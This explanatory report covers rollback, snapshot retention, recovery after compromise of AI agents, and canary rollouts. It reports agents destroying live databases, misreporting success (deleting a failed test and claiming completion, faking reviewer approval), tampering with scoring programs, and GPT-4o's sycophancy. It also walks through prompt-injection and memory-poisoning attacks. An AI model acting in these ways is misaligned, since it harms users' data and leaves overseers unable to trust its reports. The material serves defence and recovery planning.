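| Repeated an earlier action | 20 | 14 to 16 |
| Deleted unrelated data | 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Made a new, wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product | 6 | 0 |

The ranges depend on how strictly the comparison treats small differences. In 30 of the 143 cases, the method would also have matched actions that the task required, such as adding the same product again after the agent had emptied the shopping cart. A bank that used the method would block the second of two genuine $500 payments to Bob.

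After adjusting for how they picked the cases, Trofimov and Novikov estimate that 24.6% of such recoveries are harmful. The rate was 14.6% for models from 2025 and 2026 and 29.5% for older ones, but most of the cases in the newer group came from one small model. Carrying on without a rollback can therefore also lead to duplicates.

### A log that the rollback can't erase

The harness can also log every external action in a place that the rollback doesn't touch, and consult the log before the restored agent acts. ACRFence, the system that Zheng and colleagues propose, would place this check between the agent and outside services. After a rollback, a small model would compare each new request with the log:

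- If the request has the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence returns the saved result and sends nothing.
- If the purpose differs, for example because there is a new recipient, ACRFence blocks the request until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of the task.
- If the request relies on an approval that the agent has already used, ACRFence tells the agent so beforehand.

In Bob's case, the recipient and amount match and only the reference number differs, so the agent would get the first receipt back. Zheng and colleagues tested the failures but not ACRFence itself. They acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be misled by a deliberately deceptive request. For instance, it could mistake a second payment that the user wants for a repeat.

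After a rollback, a plain list of actions isn't always enough to decide how to handle an agent's next request. In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that buys one laptop for a school. It gets approval, authorises payment to one supplier, and then returns to a checkpoint from before the approval to compare another supplier. If it asks for approval again, the log has to show whether the request is for the same laptop or a different one. The researchers prove that two logs with identical requests, actions and approvals can require opposite decisions if the links between them differ. In their design, the harness records these links where the agent can't change them.

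AgentRewind, by Zhuang and colleagues, uses its log more narrowly, to rebuild the run up to a checkpoint. It takes the results of earlier steps from the log, so their effects don't happen again. Everything after the checkpoint runs for real.

### Counting approvals on the server

A service that keeps a list of used tokens can still permit the same action twice if the agent asks for a new token. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often do. In 10,152 runs where an action's outcome was left uncertain, agents requested the same action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

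Their system, CapLease, therefore keeps a lasting record of the approval itself, including the exact action and how many times the agent may carry it out:

1. When the user confirms the action, CapLease stores the approval. A later request under the same confirmation leads to this record, not to a new approval.
2. Before the agent acts, CapLease marks one use as taken and creates a fixed identifier for the request.
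3. When the service confirms the action, CapLease marks that use as complete. If a crash comes first, the agent retries with the same identifier.

In the tests, CapLease blocked all 4,036 repeated requests. The service still has to honour the identifier, or a retry after a crash could repeat the action. CapLease's own record must also never go back to an earlier state. If an operator restores a whole server, including the record, from a snapshot, used approvals become valid again.

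One approval can also cause an action to run several times if several processes resume the same paused task at once. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) found that in 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action. Requiring each process to claim the approval in a shared database before acting solved the problem, because only one claim could succeed.

Khan tested five toolkits for building agents, and no two behaved alike. According to CrewAI's documentation, finished work does not run again after a restore, but in Khan's tests it did. The documentation for LlamaIndex Workflows tells developers to make sure earlier steps are safe to repeat. A developer who moves a payment workflow from one toolkit to another could therefore introduce duplicate payments without changing the workflow's logic.

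### Outside facts and the agent's own history

An agent can avoid acting on outdated facts by rechecking them after a rollback, for example by comparing a restored mailing list with the current staff list. Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism for this in the 12 systems they reviewed, so developers have to decide which facts to check. A fact can also change between the check and the action, so it is best to check immediately before acting.

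Restoring the files and the conversation together prevents many of the inconsistencies seen in Cline and Hermes. AgentRewind's results already suggested that agents do worse when only one of the two goes back. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, provide further evidence. They stopped agents just after a change to a database, then varied whether the change was really there and whether the agent's history reported it as a success. The table gives the share of tasks completed afterwards, averaged over two models:

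| State of the database | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |
| The change is there | 49% | 38% |

In both cases, agents did better when the history was true.

Restoring the conversation makes the history less accurate when the agent's actions had external effects. It removes the record of the payment to Bob but doesn't reverse the payment. A harness could correct this by adding a note that the payment went through. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues studied agents that had saved a wrong value. Agents got 66% of the remaining items right when given a note that identified the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when given a note without useful information.

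Rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in place. Neither experiment included a rollback, but a truthful note would probably help after one too.

### Old software with old security holes

Rolling a computer back to an earlier system version also undoes the security fixes made since. Suppose an update in May closes a security hole, and an agent's changes in June break the scanner. If the user restores the April version to fix the scanner, the hole reopens.

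An attacker with temporary control of a phone could install an old version of the system and exploit its security flaws to gain lasting control. Android protects against this with a version number in each system image, which developers raise when they fix a security flaw (Android's *Use Verified Boot*). The phone stores the most recent number in storage that reveals tampering, and will not start an image with a lower one. Android's compatibility rules require this protection for the system partitions (Android's *9.10. Device Integrity*).

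On a phone with two slots, the counter can block the fallback version. Android gives an example in which each slot has two numbers, for different parts of the system:

| Numbers stored on the phone | Slot A (42 and 101) | Slot B (43 and 103) |
|---|---|---|
| 42 and 101 | Can start | Can start |
| 43 and 103 | Refused | Can start |

If the phone raised its stored numbers as soon as it installed the version in slot B, it couldn't return to slot A if the new version was faulty. It therefore makes sense to wait until the new version has proved reliable. After the numbers are raised, fixing a fault means installing a newer version. On a computer without such a counter, the user can still go back to April, but should install the May security fix before using the machine normally.

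A program's own data can lose protection in the same way. *Rollbaccine* (2025) gives the example of a program that limits password guesses and keeps the count on disk. Restoring an older copy of the disk resets the count, and the program can't distinguish the restore from an ordinary crash. The count has to be stored somewhere the rollback doesn't affect, like the number on an Android phone.

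## Why might a good snapshot be missing or useless when it is needed?

A rollback needs an undamaged snapshot that someone can find and restore. One may not exist if an agent or intruder deleted the snapshots along with the data, or if the good ones expired before anyone noticed the damage. Even a good snapshot can't undo harm outside its recovery boundary, and the restoration itself can fail. Antipov reports that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that the backups recovered only part of the data.

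### When the same account can delete the snapshots

An agent with permission to delete data can often delete the snapshots too. It may do so without bad intent, for example to free space on a full disk. It may also delete a volume and make its backups unavailable in the same step, as happened at PocketOS.

Intruders delete snapshots on purpose. MITRE ATT&CK's *Inhibit System Recovery*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, lists more than 50 groups, campaigns and malicious programs that have removed recovery copies or disabled recovery tools. Many of the programs are ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. A victim with working copies has less reason to pay. Most of the programs delete Windows shadow copies, which are usually on the same machine as the files. Cloud copies are at risk too. A group called Storm-0501 has deleted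 snapshots, restore points, storage accounts and backup services.

An intruder who takes control of an agent gets the agent's permissions, so telling the agent not to delete snapshots is weak protection. The storage system has to prevent the agent from deleting them.

The agent's account can have permission to create snapshots but not to delete them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents must not be able to make copies expire in bulk. If an agent can shorten the retention period from two weeks to one day, it can make the system delete most of the snapshots.

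**Write-once storage** prevents anyone, even someone using a stolen administrator account, from changing or deleting a copy before a date the owner has set. The drawback is that the owner can't delete a copy early either, for instance if it contains a leaked password.

With **delayed deletion**, a backup service keeps a copy for a while after it appears to have been deleted. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in its *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* that this protection fails if nobody notices the deletion in time. With a 48-hour grace period like Railway's, a volume that an agent deletes on Friday evening is gone by Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. The NCSC therefore wants backup services to send alerts about mass deletions, stopped backups and changed retention periods, through a channel that still works if the customer's own systems don't.

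**Copies on another system.** MITRE recommends keeping copies in other accounts or regions. *Compositional Threat Analysis* calls for at least one copy that is offline or under separate administration. No command from the agent can reach a disconnected disk. A cloud-synced folder is a poor substitute because it usually copies deletions too.

An intruder can also leave the copies intact and lock the owner out by deleting every account that can open them. The NCSC recommends a second means of access that doesn't depend on the owner's systems, such as a passphrase on paper that the owner can read to the backup service over the phone.

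### When nobody notices in time

Good snapshots may expire before anyone notices the damage. Some agents report it themselves, as the one that destroyed the live database in July 2026 did. Others carry on as if nothing had gone wrong, and the damage may then go unnoticed until a person opens the affected file.

Suppose a car rental firm keeps hourly snapshots for two days and daily midnight snapshots for two weeks. At 10:30 on 1 June, an agent overwrites the firm's price list with invented figures.

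| When someone notices | Newest snapshot with the real prices | Edits before the damage that it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June, 15:00 | 1 June, 10:00 | Up to 30 minutes' worth |
| 3 June, 09:00 | 1 June, 10:00 | Up to 30 minutes' worth |
| 3 June, 11:00 | 1 June, 00:00 | Up to 10.5 hours' worth |
| 14 June, 23:00 | 1 June, 00:00 | Up to 10.5 hours' worth |
| 15 June, 01:00 | None | All of them |

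The system deletes the last good snapshot at midnight at the start of 15 June, and after that every remaining snapshot contains the invented prices. The firm had about 13 and a half days to notice, not 14, because the last good snapshot was already 10.5 hours old when the agent made its mistake. If a system takes a snapshot at every interval *i* and keeps each one for a period *R*, the time available to notice a mistake is between *R* − *i* and *R*, so this firm can count on only 13 days.

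Keeping a few copies for much longer gives people more time to notice damage. The NCSC gives the example of keeping daily backups for a month and monthly backups for a year. With that schedule, the firm could recover its price list in October from a copy made up to a month before the damage, which would be good enough for a list that rarely changes. A month-old booking database would lack hundreds of bookings, but the firm could still use it to look up individual records.

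The NCSC also recommends keeping backups for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number. With a fixed number, an attacker could push out the good backups by quickly making many corrupted ones. A busy agent could also push out good backups by accident. Claude Code keeps file copies for only the last 100 checkpoints, so in a session with more than 100 prompts, the user can no longer restore files to the earliest checkpoints.

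Whoever discovers the damage should first pause the automatic deletion of old snapshots. At 23:00 on 14 June, the firm has one hour left to save the only good daily snapshot.

Some attacks take effect only after a delay. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes how outside content can cause an assistant to save a false memory about its user, which the assistant may act on long after the content is gone. If the first visible effect came three weeks later, all of the rental firm's snapshots would have been taken after the attack.

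### What restoring the machine doesn't remove

Suppose the rental firm's agent reads an email containing hidden instructions for agents, an attack called prompt injection, and follows them. It sends the attacker an access key, adds a new user to the firm's cloud account, and saves a rule in its memory, the notes it keeps between sessions. It also runs a program that installs a start-up script and alters the machine's firmware, the basic software stored on its chips.

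| What the attack leaves behind | After a rollback of system files only | After restoring the whole disk from before the attack | What else the firm has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up script in the home directory | Stays | Gone | Check any newer files before copying them back |
| The attacker's copy of the access key | Still works | Still works | Revoke the key and issue a new one |
| New user in the cloud account | Stays | Stays | Delete the user and review the account's permissions |
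| Altered firmware | Stays | Stays | Reinstall it from the manufacturer's copy |
| Rule in agent memory on the disk | Stays | Gone | Look for other copies of the rule |
| Rule in agent memory stored online | Stays | Stays | Delete the rule and anything based on it |
| The email, on the mail server | Stays | Stays | Remove it before the agent reads it again |

Restoring the disk without revoking the attacker's key lets the attacker back in. NIST's *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an organisation that restores its directory of user accounts while an intruder still controls an account that manages the directory, so the intruder keeps their access. A forgotten administrator account can have the same effect.

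With agents, it can be hard to tell which credentials to revoke. *Always-On Agents* found almost no research on retiring an agent's access tokens when their purpose ends, or on recording which credential permitted which action. Without such a record, it is safest to revoke every credential the agent could reach.

An agent may recognise a planted rule and still leave it in place. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted one of three instructions in the agent's memory files: add code that reveals a private key, install an outdated package with known security holes, or recommend a particular credit card. They did ten runs for each combination of model and instruction, and each run had a test session, an unrelated session and a second test session.

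| Model | Test sessions in which the agent obeyed | Runs in which the instruction was still in memory at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.7% | 96.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 50.0% |

Opus never revealed the key, but it left that instruction in the file in all ten runs. When it found the credit card rule, it warned the user and usually left the rule for them to delete. That is reasonable if someone is there to answer, but if not, a weaker model may obey the rule in a later session. GPT-5.2 sometimes deleted the credit card rule, but it also moved the package instruction into the workspace's most trusted file without recognising it as an attack.

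Cleaning the memory file may not be enough either. Haiku added the key-revealing code in 60% of first test sessions and in all second sessions. Gadgil and colleagues explain that by the second session, the code from the first was part of the project, so it looked like normal practice. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that recovery should cover summaries and other material derived from a bad memory. It also advises isolating suspect entries before deleting them, to preserve evidence for investigators.

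Gadgil and colleagues planted the instructions themselves, because they had found it hard to use outside content to make agents overwrite their memory files. *Hidden in Memory* did get ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save false memories, so the difficulty probably depends on the kind of memory.

Telling an agent that a rule is wrong doesn't delete the rule from its memory. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes how an agent can accept a correction and then return to the bad rule in a later task, when it retrieves the rule again.

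**Clearing memory without losing the good entries.** *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agents' memory operations, reports a test with 30 malicious entries. It scores each clean-up method like this:

RC = HarmonicMean(ER, UR) × RR

ER measures how many bad entries the method removes, UR how much useful memory it keeps, and RR how well it stops removed entries from coming back. A method scores zero if it does nothing, because ER is zero, or if it wipes the whole memory, because UR is zero. A method with an ER of 0.8 and a UR of 0.9 would score 0.85 if no removed entries came back, but only 0.42 with an RR of 0.5.

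Scanning the text for suspicious content scored 0.036, because a plausible false statement doesn't look like an attack. Rolling back and checking where each entry came from worked better. No automatic method could remove a malicious instruction from a true and useful entry without losing the useful part, so a person has to review such entries.

**The order of work.** *Compositional Threat Analysis* sets out a response to a compromised agent:

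1. Revoke the agent's credentials, block outgoing connections, stop automatic synchronisation and make shared storage read-only. This limits the harm even if nobody yet knows where the attacker's instructions are.
2. Save the logs, and record the exact state of the model, its instructions, tools and memory.
3. Rebuild each part from a protected copy known to be good.
4. Issue new credentials, test the agent, and restore its access to networks and messaging gradually.

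Researchers have paid little attention to recovery. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, counted 452 safeguards in the literature and classed only two as recovery measures and another 14 as corrective.

### When the restoration fails

An agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a TV show weeks before its release, according to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware). The show can't air, so the producers apparently had no usable copy.

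A copy can exist and still be useless. A Btrfs snapshot that contains an empty folder in place of a nested subvolume looks normal until someone opens the folder. An encrypted backup can't be read without its key, which may be on the server that the agent has just deleted. An attacker can also make the backup useless by deleting only the key. The NCSC suggests printing the master key and keeping it in a safe.

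Undocumented dependencies can disrupt recovery even when every copy is good. The rental firm's booking program might need a login service, which needs a password stored on a third machine. If nobody has written this down, the team restores the database and then finds that no one can log in. Bartock and colleagues recommend mapping these dependencies so that the team restores each system only after the ones it needs.

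### A restoration drill

Bartock and colleagues recommend both discussion exercises, in which staff talk through an incident while some of them play the attacker, and tests on real systems. Tests can disrupt normal work, but it is better to discover a missing password during a test than during a real emergency. A drill at the rental firm could go like this:

1. The organiser announces that at 10:30 an agent deleted the booking database and its hourly snapshots, and that its credentials may be in an attacker's hands.
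2. The team revokes the agent's credentials. In a drill, these can be test credentials.
3. On a separate network, the team restores the midnight copy from another system, using only the written plan and the emergency accounts.
4. Someone who didn't do the restoration checks the number of bookings, opens the most recent one and makes a trial booking.
5. The team records each delay and updates the plan.

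The results might look like this:

| Measure | Objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the agent's credentials stopped working | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Time until a trial booking succeeded | 2 hours | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Work lost | 12 hours | 10 hours 30 minutes |
| Copies that restored correctly | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Dependencies missing from the plan | 0 | 2 |

Most of these measures resemble ones that Bartock and colleagues suggest, such as the share of successful and timely restorations and the number of previously unidentified dependencies. The time to revoke credentials matters particularly for agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends regular exercises to help contain incidents faster.

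In this drill, the firm met its objective for lost work but took too long to recover. If the delay came from the two missing dependencies, correcting the plan will help more than taking snapshots more often. The failed copy also needs attention, since it might be the only one left in a real incident.

Bartock and colleagues warn that measuring can do harm if it slows the recovery or rushes the investigation, so it is best for tools to record times automatically. They leave the frequency of drills to each organisation. It makes sense to repeat a drill when an agent receives a new tool or wider permissions, because either can add something the old plan doesn't restore.

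### Who should decide to roll back?

The agent has a record of what it just did and can react within seconds. But it can't undo harm it hasn't detected, and it may choose a bad remedy, such as a ZFS rollback that destroys newer snapshots. If an attacker controls the agent, its judgement can't be trusted. Letting an agent discard its own staged changes is reasonable, because a mistake would lose only the agent's own work.

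An automatic rollback rule works at night and avoids the fatigue people get from approving prompts, but it reacts only to what it measures. STRATUS's severity score, for example, doesn't count lost data. A rule can also treat a brief network fault as damage and discard hours of good work. An attacker who learns what triggers the rule might deliberately cause a rollback to restore a used approval or an old security hole.

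Automatic rules are better suited to stopping an agent than to restoring data. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six government agencies in five countries, recommends rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If the alarm is false, someone can restore the permissions, whereas an automatic rollback may already have erased other people's work.

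A person can find out whether a strange change was intentional and whom a rollback would affect, but people are slow. The joint guidance acknowledges that agents can act faster than humans can monitor them. People also approve things out of habit, and a tired administrator may restore the wrong copy. The guidance still calls for human approval where mistakes would do serious harm, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. Rolling back a shared database can amount to both, because it erases every record added since the snapshot.

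| Decision | Who should make it | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the agent's own staged changes | The agent | Keeps damage it didn't notice |
| Suspend the agent and its credentials | An automatic rule | Interrupts useful work |
| Pause the deletion of old snapshots | An automatic rule | Fills the disk |
| Roll back data or a machine that other people use | A person | Acts too late or restores the wrong copy |

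A person can also find it hard to time a recovery. Bartock and colleagues warn that starting too early can destroy evidence and alert an intruder, who may then change tactics. They want investigators to learn first what the intruder is after and how the intruder keeps access. If an agent has deleted the wrong folder by mistake, there is no intruder to alert, and waiting only prolongs the outage. So the person in charge has to judge early whether the incident is an accident or an attack. If it isn't clear, they can suspend the agent and copy the damaged state before restoring anything.

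Bartock and colleagues advise organisations to write down when the recovery plan applies and to name at least two managers who can activate it. If only one manager can, recovery from a deletion at 3 a.m. may have to wait until that person wakes up.

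## How does a canary rollout catch a faulty agent, and what does it miss?

In a canary rollout, the operator tries the new version on a few users while most stay on the old one, so a bad release leaves fewer machines to restore. The rollout catches faults that are frequent, appear quickly and affect something the operator measures. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation app Waze expects canary releases to prevent about a quarter of the incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice.

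Agents are harder to judge than a navigation service. A failed web request usually returns an error code, whereas an agent that deletes the wrong folder may report that the job is done.

### A new agent version, released in stages

Google's engineers wrote their procedure for web services, but an agent service can follow the same steps. With 10,000 tasks a day, a release could go like this:

1. The operator gives the new version to a random 5% of users. It is better to assign whole users than single tasks, because one task often builds on another. If the new version misfiles a user's documents on Monday and the old version gets Tuesday's task, the old version may fail because of the new one's mistake.
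2. Both versions run over the same days. Comparing this week's new version with last week's old one would also pick up every other change between the two weeks, such as a public holiday.
3. The operator compares the two groups on measures chosen before the release.
4. If the results are similar, the operator widens the release. If they are unclear, the operator holds it at 5% and collects more data. If the new version is clearly worse, the operator rolls it back.

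*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared system at Google that automates much of this. The system compares key metrics during a release, and the release process can then continue, roll back the change or alert a person.

The canary group has to resemble the users who will get the version later, and the trial has to include enough of their work. Google notes that uniform requests need less traffic than varied ones. Agents therefore need more, since one user's task may be to rename a file and another's to rebuild a database. The trial must also last long enough for tasks to finish. If some take two days, a one-day canary will include only the shorter ones.

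**Choosing measures.** Google advises ranking measures by how well they reveal problems users would notice, and using perhaps a dozen at most. False alarms are one reason to keep the list short. If each of 12 unrelated measures has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, there is a 46% chance that at least one will, and operators learn to ignore a canary that is often wrong. Each measure should also cover a period no longer than the canary. Otherwise, if operators check the past hour's error count half an hour into the canary, it will include errors from before the canary began.

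Google suggests starting with a very small group and the plainest signs of trouble, then adding subtler measures as the group grows. For an agent, the stages might be:

| Share of users | Minimum time | What the operator compares |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 day | Crashes, deletions outside the project folder |
| 5% | 3 days | The same, plus files that users restore from snapshots |
| 25% | 1 week | The same, plus complaints and tasks that users have to repeat |
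| 100% | No limit | The same measures, against fixed limits |

Fixed limits are useful in the earlier stages too, because the two groups may share systems. If the new version fills a shared disk, the old version's tasks will fail as well, and a comparison will show two equally bad groups.

### A change that an agent spreads across a fleet

When an agent updates five of 200 office computers first, the canary group consists of machines instead of users. The deployment tool lets the agent continue only after a separate program has checked those five.

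The agent shouldn't check its own work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests. Agents in other sessions falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

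A random choice of five machines can miss a fault that depends on the hardware. If 10 of the 200 computers have a disk controller that the update breaks, five random machines will include at least one of them only 23% of the time. Even 25 random machines would miss all ten about a quarter of the time. Choosing one computer of each model and a few with unusual software is better.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update without such stages, and it crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). The update contained new rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that a type of rule introduced in February had 21 fields, but the program that read the rules received only 20 values. Tests and several earlier releases didn't reveal the mismatch because their rules accepted anything in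 the 21st field. On 19 July, one new rule required a particular value there, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

Releasing the rule to a small group first would very probably have exposed this fault, because the crash came the next time Windows sent the program a relevant notification. CrowdStrike concluded that it should release every such rule in stages, and it now sends new rules to successively larger groups, pausing at each to collect data. It also lets customers choose where and when they receive updates. About 99% of sensors of the affected type were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

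The rules were configuration data, not program code. Changing an agent's instructions, memory files or tool descriptions can alter what the agent does on every machine, though these are also easy to regard as minor settings.

The CrowdStrike case also shows why operators should count a canary computer that stops reporting as a failure. A crashed computer sends no error report, so an operator who counts only reported errors might see none from the canary group and widen the release.

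### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the new version receives a copy of a real task and proposes actions but doesn't carry them out. The old version does the work, and the operator compares its actions with the ones the new version proposed. Google calls the equivalent practice for web services "traffic teeing".

A shadow run is not a canary, because no user depends on the new version. That makes it a good way to look for destructive actions before anyone is exposed to them. The difficulty is that an agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one. A harness can supply recorded results only while the new version does the same as the old one. For example, a user might ask an agent to archive some drafts:

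| Step | Old version, working on the real files | New version, in the shadow run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the folder | Asks for the same list and receives the recorded one |
| 2 | Creates an archive folder | Asks to do the same and receives the recorded result |
| 3 | Moves 12 drafts into it | Asks to delete the 12 drafts, for which no recorded result exists |

Here the shadow run has found a serious fault and can stop. But if the new version had first made a harmless request to compress the drafts, the run would also have stopped, and the operator wouldn't have learned what the agent would do next. Running the new version in a copy of the machine, such as a TClone fork, lets the agent continue.

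Copying the machine doesn't copy the outside world, so the harness has to block emails and payments or send them to an imitation service. Web visits should also be handled with care, since a web address can carry private data. Google similarly warns that artificial traffic on a billing system might cause it to charge real customers. Avoiding the dangerous parts of a system makes the test safer but leaves those parts untested.

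Shared systems can also distort a shadow run. If both versions use the same cache (a store of recently used data), one may seem faster only because the other has just fetched the same data.

### How many tasks does a canary need?

If a new version fails in a share *p* of its tasks, and the failures are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* tasks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that a single task goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rest is the chance of at least one failure. For a fault that destroys data in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, a canary that receives 500 tasks a day would give these results:

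| Length of canary | Tasks | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 500 | 39% |
| 3 days | 1,500 | 78% |
| 6 days | 3,000 | 95% |

About three failures are likely in 3,000 tasks, so about three users would lose data unless the operator stops the rollout after the first failure. For a fault as bad as a wiped drive, one confirmed case should be enough to pause the release.

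If none of the 3,000 tasks fails, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but it may not be zero. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks has a 74% chance of not appearing in a canary of this size. It would then harm about one user a day after the full release.

The formula also assumes that someone detects every failure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If an operator's monitor catches only half of all failures, the canary needs about 6,000 tasks instead of 3,000.

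Most agents already fail at times, so a single failure often doesn't show that the new version is worse. The operator then has to compare two failure rates, p₁ and p₂. The usual estimate of the number of tasks needed for each version is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 7.85 comes from two common choices, 5% significance and 80% power. The test therefore has a 5% chance of finding a difference between equally good versions, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size.

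| Failure rate of one version | Failure rate of the other | Tasks needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 4.1% | About 340 |
| 20% | 23% | About 2,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

A canary is slow to detect a small difference in failure rates when failures are rare, even if one version fails twice as often as the other. In a 5% canary, the old version handles 19 times as many tasks as the new one, which slightly reduces the number of tasks the new version needs for the comparison. It still needs about 16,000 to distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from 0.2%. If it handles 500 tasks a day, that takes about a month.

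The first row of the table comes from tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety assessment company, that measure how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

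Astra probably does cheat less, but it is unclear by how much. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent that cheats once in a scenario may well do so again, so five repeats provide less information than five different tasks. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval (the range of rates that fit the data reasonably well) runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. About 140 independent runs would give an interval that wide, far fewer than the 340 runs in the table.

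If a canary's 3,000 tasks come from 30 customers who each ask for nearly the same thing 100 times, they may reveal little more than 30 varied tasks would.

### GPT-4o passed its user test

Even with enough data, a canary can miss a fault if the operator measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT is not a computer-use agent, but the update went through the kind of trial an agent might get.

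OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing an update. The new version did well on OpenAI's own test questions. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who received it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, its term for excessive eagerness to please. It relied on the favourable results and released the update.

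One of OpenAI's changes to the model's training rewarded answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably helped cause the fault, but the A/B test also used them as one of its measures of success. An agent trained to finish tasks quickly could similarly pass a canary if the operator mainly measured speed and completed tasks, even if the agent had begun to delete files that got in its way.

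The release itself was fast:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Recognised the problem and changed the model's instructions late that night to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI had paused the rollout at 10% of users over the weekend, it might have received the same warnings while exposing far fewer people. Some people may have acted on the model's bad advice in the three days before the rollback, and restoring the old version couldn't undo that.

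OpenAI has since promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B test looks good. The same policy makes sense for agents. For example, if three experienced testers dislike how a new version handles files, the operator can review its actions before releasing it to more people.

### Three separate changes to Claude Code

Claude Code, as an agent, provides a more direct example. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the underlying model:

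| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waiting times | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less capable |
| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, and the agent forgot why it was doing things |
| An instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

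Anthropic knew from its own tests that reduced reasoning would make the agent slightly less capable, and accepted this in return for speed. Users disagreed with that tradeoff, but a canary that tracked how many people switched the setting back might not have shown this, because most users kept the new default.

The idle-session bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour, which short tests don't cover. Many employees also used a different version of the program from the public one. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause.

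The instruction about short messages had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the problem only when it ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions one at a time. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop. By the estimate above, detecting a fall in completed tasks from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 tasks per version, so an operator could easily miss a drop of this size in a small test.

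The changes started on different dates and affected different users, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Google recommends running only one canary at a time, partly to avoid such confusion. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, published an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls.

Anthropic has promised to have more of its staff use the public version and to test every change to the agent's instructions with each model. It will also gradually roll out changes that might make the agent less capable, with a soak period to give slow faults time to appear. The announcement doesn't specify which results would stop a rollout, and without such a rule, an operator under pressure to release may explain away a bad result.

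Some AI companies also release whole models in stages. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a group of large firms because the model can find and exploit security flaws. This restricts who can misuse the model, but it is a poor canary for other users because large firms have security teams and tested backups. A version that does little harm at those firms might do much more on a home computer.

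### Failures that appear later or spread between agents

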